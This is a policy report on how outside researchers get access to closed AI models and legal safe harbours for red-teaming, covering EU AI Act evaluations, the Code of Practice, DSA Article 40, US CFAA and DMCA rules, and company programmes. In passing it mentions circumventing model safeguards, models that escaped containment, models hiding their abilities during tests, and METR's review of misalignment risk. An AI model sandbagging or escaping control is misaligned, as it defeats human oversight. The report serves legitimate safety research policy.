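An exemption frees a research group from duties a law would otherwise impose. A right of access requires someone else to let the group use a model or see data. A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from lawsuits, prosecution or bans for testing a model.

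A group can have a regulatory exemption without having access to closed models or a safe harbour for testing them. New York's academic exemption does not entitle a Columbia laboratory to use any closed model, and it does not protect the laboratory if a developer closes its account for writing prompts that provoke dangerous answers. A company's promise not to sue under a safe harbour is of little use to a researcher whose application for access the company never answers.

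None of the three US state laws gives researchers a right of access or a safe harbour. In California and New York, a large developer must publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it could truthfully report that none did. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but the auditors will check compliance, and the company being audited will hire them.

### Evaluations by the AI Office

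The EU's AI Act gives the regulator, rather than outside researchers, a right of access to closed models. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* web page, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already obtained are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and a provider that refuses access risks a fine.

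This access can go much deeper than an ordinary account. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets the European Commission ask for access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running, and to have every level of access the provider's own employees have. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the company cannot see which tests the evaluators run.

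An academic could take part as an appointed expert. The Commission can select experts through an open call, keep a standing list, buy their services, or appoint members of the AI Act's scientific panel directly. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule counts against the people with the most experience, because those who have tested unreleased models have usually done so under an agreement with a developer.

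The experts work on the Commission's questions, not their own, and must keep business secrets confidential. A researcher who suspects that a model hides its abilities during tests cannot demand an evaluation, but the scientific panel can prompt one by sending the AI Office a formal alert about a systemic risk. Her best option may be to persuade the panel's members to send one.

Members of the AI Act's scientific panel took up their posts in June 2026 and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They have already contributed questions to the information requests that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. The AI Office has not announced an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody yet knows how much access it will demand or how much of the result it will publish.

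### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, but they may do this internally. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice goes further, with separate commitments on outside testing before and after release.

Before release, a company that has signed the chapter must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. It can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed an assessment, or if it searched early and could not find anyone suitable. One example of such a search in the Code is a public call open for 20 business days. Evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

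The company has to give these evaluators adequate time and resources, including computing power and engineering support. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Where a test calls for it, access should include the model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards, because evaluators can't tell from a safeguarded model's refusal whether it could have given dangerous help.

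After release, signatories must provide "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can give this access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by releasing the weights. They must "publish suitable criteria for assessing applications" from evaluators. They may not train on the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission, which keeps the test questions out of the next model's training data.

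Signatories promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They do not deliberately access or misuse confidential user data unlawfully, and they delete any they come across.
- They do not use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety.
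- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing faults.

Under that procedure, the company can normally delay publication for up to 30 business days after learning of the findings. The delay can be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. An evaluator who found an easy way to get bioweapon instructions from a model could therefore face a much longer delay than one who found that the model flatters its users.

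These commitments come close to a combined right of access and safe harbour, but they have several gaps. The promise not to retaliate most naturally covers evaluators the company has accepted, so a doctoral student who tests the model uninvited probably cannot rely on it. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are "adequate". Access after release is for monitoring systemic risks, chiefly biological and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, so a group studying bias in hiring might not qualify. Companies can also withhold free access to a model that is no riskier than an earlier one.

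The definition of independence could also exclude some nonprofits. It requires that an evaluator have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A university with one small grant from the company would probably qualify, but an institute that got half its budget from the company probably would not.

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. No Chinese developer of a leading model is on the list. Many of the 21 have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter does not affect them. The chapter's drafters expected only about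 5 to 15 providers to have such models.

A signatory that broke these commitments would lose an easy way to show that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office could question it. The evaluator probably could not sue, because the Code is not a contract with her.

### The Digital Services Act comparison

EU law already gives researchers a stronger right of access to social media companies' data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets "vetted researchers" apply for internal data from very large platforms and search engines. These are services the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025.

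Researchers apply to a national regulator instead of the company. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. Their project must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them, and they must publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for a change if it lacks the data, or if access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets, and the regulator decides whether to grant it.

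| Question | Digital Services Act, Article 40 | AI Act, Article 92 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the researchers? | A national regulator | The Commission | The AI company |
| Who chooses the research question? | The researchers, within the law's purpose | The Commission | The evaluators, within the risks covered |
| What do they get? | Platform data | A model, potentially including its weights | Mainly use of a model |
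| Can the company refuse? | It can ask for changes | No, without risking a fine | It can reject applicants |
| What happens to the results? | The researchers must publish them | The Commission receives them | The evaluators can publish, usually within six weeks |

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. Article 40 would apply to an AI company only if the Commission designated one of its services as a very large platform or search engine. Researchers could then request data about that service, such as records of how often it gave harmful answers, but they could not use Article 40 to run experiments on a version of the model without safeguards.

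A similar right for AI models would need some changes, because a platform can hand over a dataset once, while a model evaluation may take weeks of computing and help from the company's engineers. The regulator would have to decide how much of that the company must supply for free. But the basic arrangement, in which a public body vets the researcher and the company can raise specific objections, would work equally well for models and would stop the company from choosing which researchers can scrutinize it.

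### The legal risks of uninvited testing

Most outside researchers test closed models through ordinary accounts, without an invitation or a right of access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) examined the policies of seven AI companies and found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work. For example, the terms banned attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, even by people who wanted to report the weakness.

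The usual penalty for researchers is losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but one case is public. The artist Reid Southen showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted film scenes, and the company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

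The paper also describes less visible effects. Some researchers avoided the most dangerous subjects or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who already did safety research, and the paper acknowledges that it leaves out anyone the risks had deterred entirely. The evidence shows that bans happened, but not how often. The paper also reviewed policies as they stood in early 2024.

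In the United States, two federal laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue anyone who accesses its computers without authorisation, and some violations are crimes. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software.

Breaking a company's terms does not necessarily violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are entitled to access information do not violate the Act just by using it for a forbidden purpose. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court that covers California held that breaching a website's terms is not enough by itself, but that someone whose permission the owner has explicitly revoked cannot use technical tricks to get back in. A red-teamer's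 legal position is therefore much weaker after a ban.

The Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges for "good-faith security research." This policy does not stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, while much AI safety research looks for other problems, such as false, discriminatory or manipulative answers.

### The 2024 copyright ruling

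Every three years the US Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions from section 1201. In October 2024 it denied a request to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The exemption would have protected researchers who tested models for bias or harmful output.

The refusal was less damaging than it looks because Shira Perlmutter, the head of the U.S. Copyright Office, concluded that the researchers' problems came from companies' control over their own platforms. The office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) explains that petitioners must show that the ban on circumvention itself harms lawful uses of copyrighted works, or is likely to. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that Perlmutter thought legislators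 or another agency might be better placed to act. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, had supported an exemption.

The Copyright Office also clarified that several common research methods do not violate section 1201 on their own, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. The table compares that clarification with the other risks.

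| What the researcher does | Company's terms | Section 1201 | CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes prompts that get round safeguards | Usually a breach | Not a violation by itself | Low risk while the account is open |
| Exceeds a limit on the rate of requests | Usually a breach | Not a violation by itself | Unclear |
| Opens a new account after a ban | Usually a breach | Not a violation by itself | Higher risk, because the company has withdrawn permission |
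| Breaks encryption to study a model for bias | Usually a breach | Probably a violation | High risk |

This kind of explanation gives researchers a good argument in court, but an exemption would have given them more certainty. The existing exemption for security research does not clearly cover someone who breaks encryption to study bias, because bias is not a security flaw.

On 28 October 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed renewing every existing exemption except one for medical device repair, which it will examine more closely (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). It also grouped the petitions for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December to submit evidence, and the new exemptions should take effect in October 2027. AI trustworthiness researchers were refused an exemption in 2024, so they have none to renew and could gain protection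 in this round only through one of the ten classes.

### Proposals for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its rules for disclosing faults. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend researchers' accounts, review their applications for access independently and promptly, and restore any account it suspended by mistake.

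In return, researchers would have to report faults promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. That is longer than the six weeks a company can normally demand under the EU's Code of Practice. The protection would cover any unwanted behaviour by a model, including everything the model's usage policy prohibits.

The proposal depends heavily on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved that decision, so either company could withdraw the protection from someone whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues wanted good faith to be judged by the researcher's conduct, in court if necessary.

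A company's promise cannot protect researchers from prosecution. Generating some kinds of images is a crime in many countries, even for testing, so only governments could provide a safe harbour for that work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the case for a safe harbour to US policymakers, noting that Congress already encourages protections for security research but not for AI safety research.

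*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and a larger group of colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes with legal protection at each company, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models, so reporting it to a single developer can leave many users exposed.

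### Which companies have adopted one

Several companies have adopted part of the proposal. In 2024 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had bug bounties, which pay people to report faults, and some had safe harbours. Both mostly covered traditional security problems such as breaking into an account. After seeing an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still ambiguous.

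Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have since made wider promises by accepting the Code of Practice's ban on retaliation, which covers publication as well as testing. The ban is probably the broadest safe harbour leading developers have accepted, although it mainly helps evaluators they have chosen.

A third version comes from HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations. In January, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that authorises good-faith testing of AI systems. The company's policy chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the text builds on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's earlier safe harbour for security research, which many organisations have adopted. The new text protects researchers only if the company whose model they are testing has adopted it.

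### How researchers get access now

| Route | Who qualifies | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Any customer | The researcher | The researcher, who risks a ban |
| Company research programme | Applicants the company selects | Often the company, through free credits | Depends on the programme's terms |
| Restricted model | Organisations in approved fields | Depends on the company's terms | Depends on the company's terms |
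| Code of Practice, after release | Independent evaluators who meet published criteria | The company provides access; the Code does not mention salaries | The evaluator, after a limited delay |
| Negotiated review | Organisations the company agrees to work with | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
| AI Office evaluation | Experts the Commission appoints | The Commission | The Commission |

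Company research programmes mostly give researchers free or discounted access to released models. Longpre and colleagues reported that some programmes never told applicants they had been rejected, and that researchers believed it helped to know somebody at the company. They attributed part of this to backlogs and small staffs rather than deliberate favouritism.

Restricted models have narrower eligibility rules. In its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic kept Fable open to everyone and allowed organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. A university hospital could therefore qualify more easily than a nonprofit that studies deception, even if the nonprofit had a good scientific reason to compare the two versions. Access can also end for reasons outside the company's control, as it did during the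 June 2026 shutdown.

A negotiated review can go much further than any of these. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

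METR also saw examples that do not appear in the public version of the report. These led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of METR's review still cannot check the examples.

The review is good evidence that a company will sometimes let an outsider publish unfavorable findings. It does not show how often other companies refuse such reviews or negotiate the removal of criticism, because those cases leave no public record. Payment could also influence evaluators. METR has said in the past that it does not take money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. An evaluator without independent donors might have to charge the company it was evaluating.

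A university should read the publication terms especially carefully. If a company can veto the findings, researchers may be unable to report a fault, and a US university could also lose the fundamental research exclusion from export controls.

### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Developers' main concern is misuse, since somebody planning a cyberattack could claim to be a red-teamer. Longpre and colleagues reply that a legal safe harbour protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules, so it would not protect criminals. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less so for account suspensions, because the model may already have given a dangerous answer by the time the company has proof of bad intent.

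Vetting researchers in advance would deal with much of that problem. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let universities, nonprofits or the US national AI research resource approve researchers and give them traceable API keys. Each institution would be responsible for misuse by its own people. Meta has shared social media data in a similar way through the University of Michigan. Companies could still undermine the scheme by accepting only a few friendly institutions, and researchers without an institution would need another route.

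Trade secrets are another reason for caution. A model's written reasoning can help a competitor imitate it, and its weights embody most of what the company spent on training. An evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement, but a broad one may prevent her from publishing. The Code of Practice takes a reasonable approach by requiring evaluators to protect commercial secrets while leaving them in control of publishing their findings. Secrecy and publication will still sometimes conflict, for instance when a safeguard fails because of a design the company wants to keep secret.

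Every extra person with deep access also makes a model's weights easier to steal. Companies can reduce this risk by having evaluators work on company machines, and under the Code they can require background checks for anyone who can read unreleased weights. The risk of theft is a good reason not to send copies of the weights to dozens of laboratories, but it does little to justify refusing API access to a version with fewer safeguards, because that access reveals dangerous answers without exposing the weights.

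Developers also point to a shortage of qualified testers. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) reports that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that they design their studies inconsistently because technical standards are lacking. The forum represents large AI developers, which have an interest in keeping control over access, but the claim is plausible because academic groups have limited computing power and security. The shortage is partly a result of limits on access, though, because people learn to evaluate advanced models by working with them. A company that published its selection criteria and accepted a few new groups each year would gradually have more evaluators to choose from.
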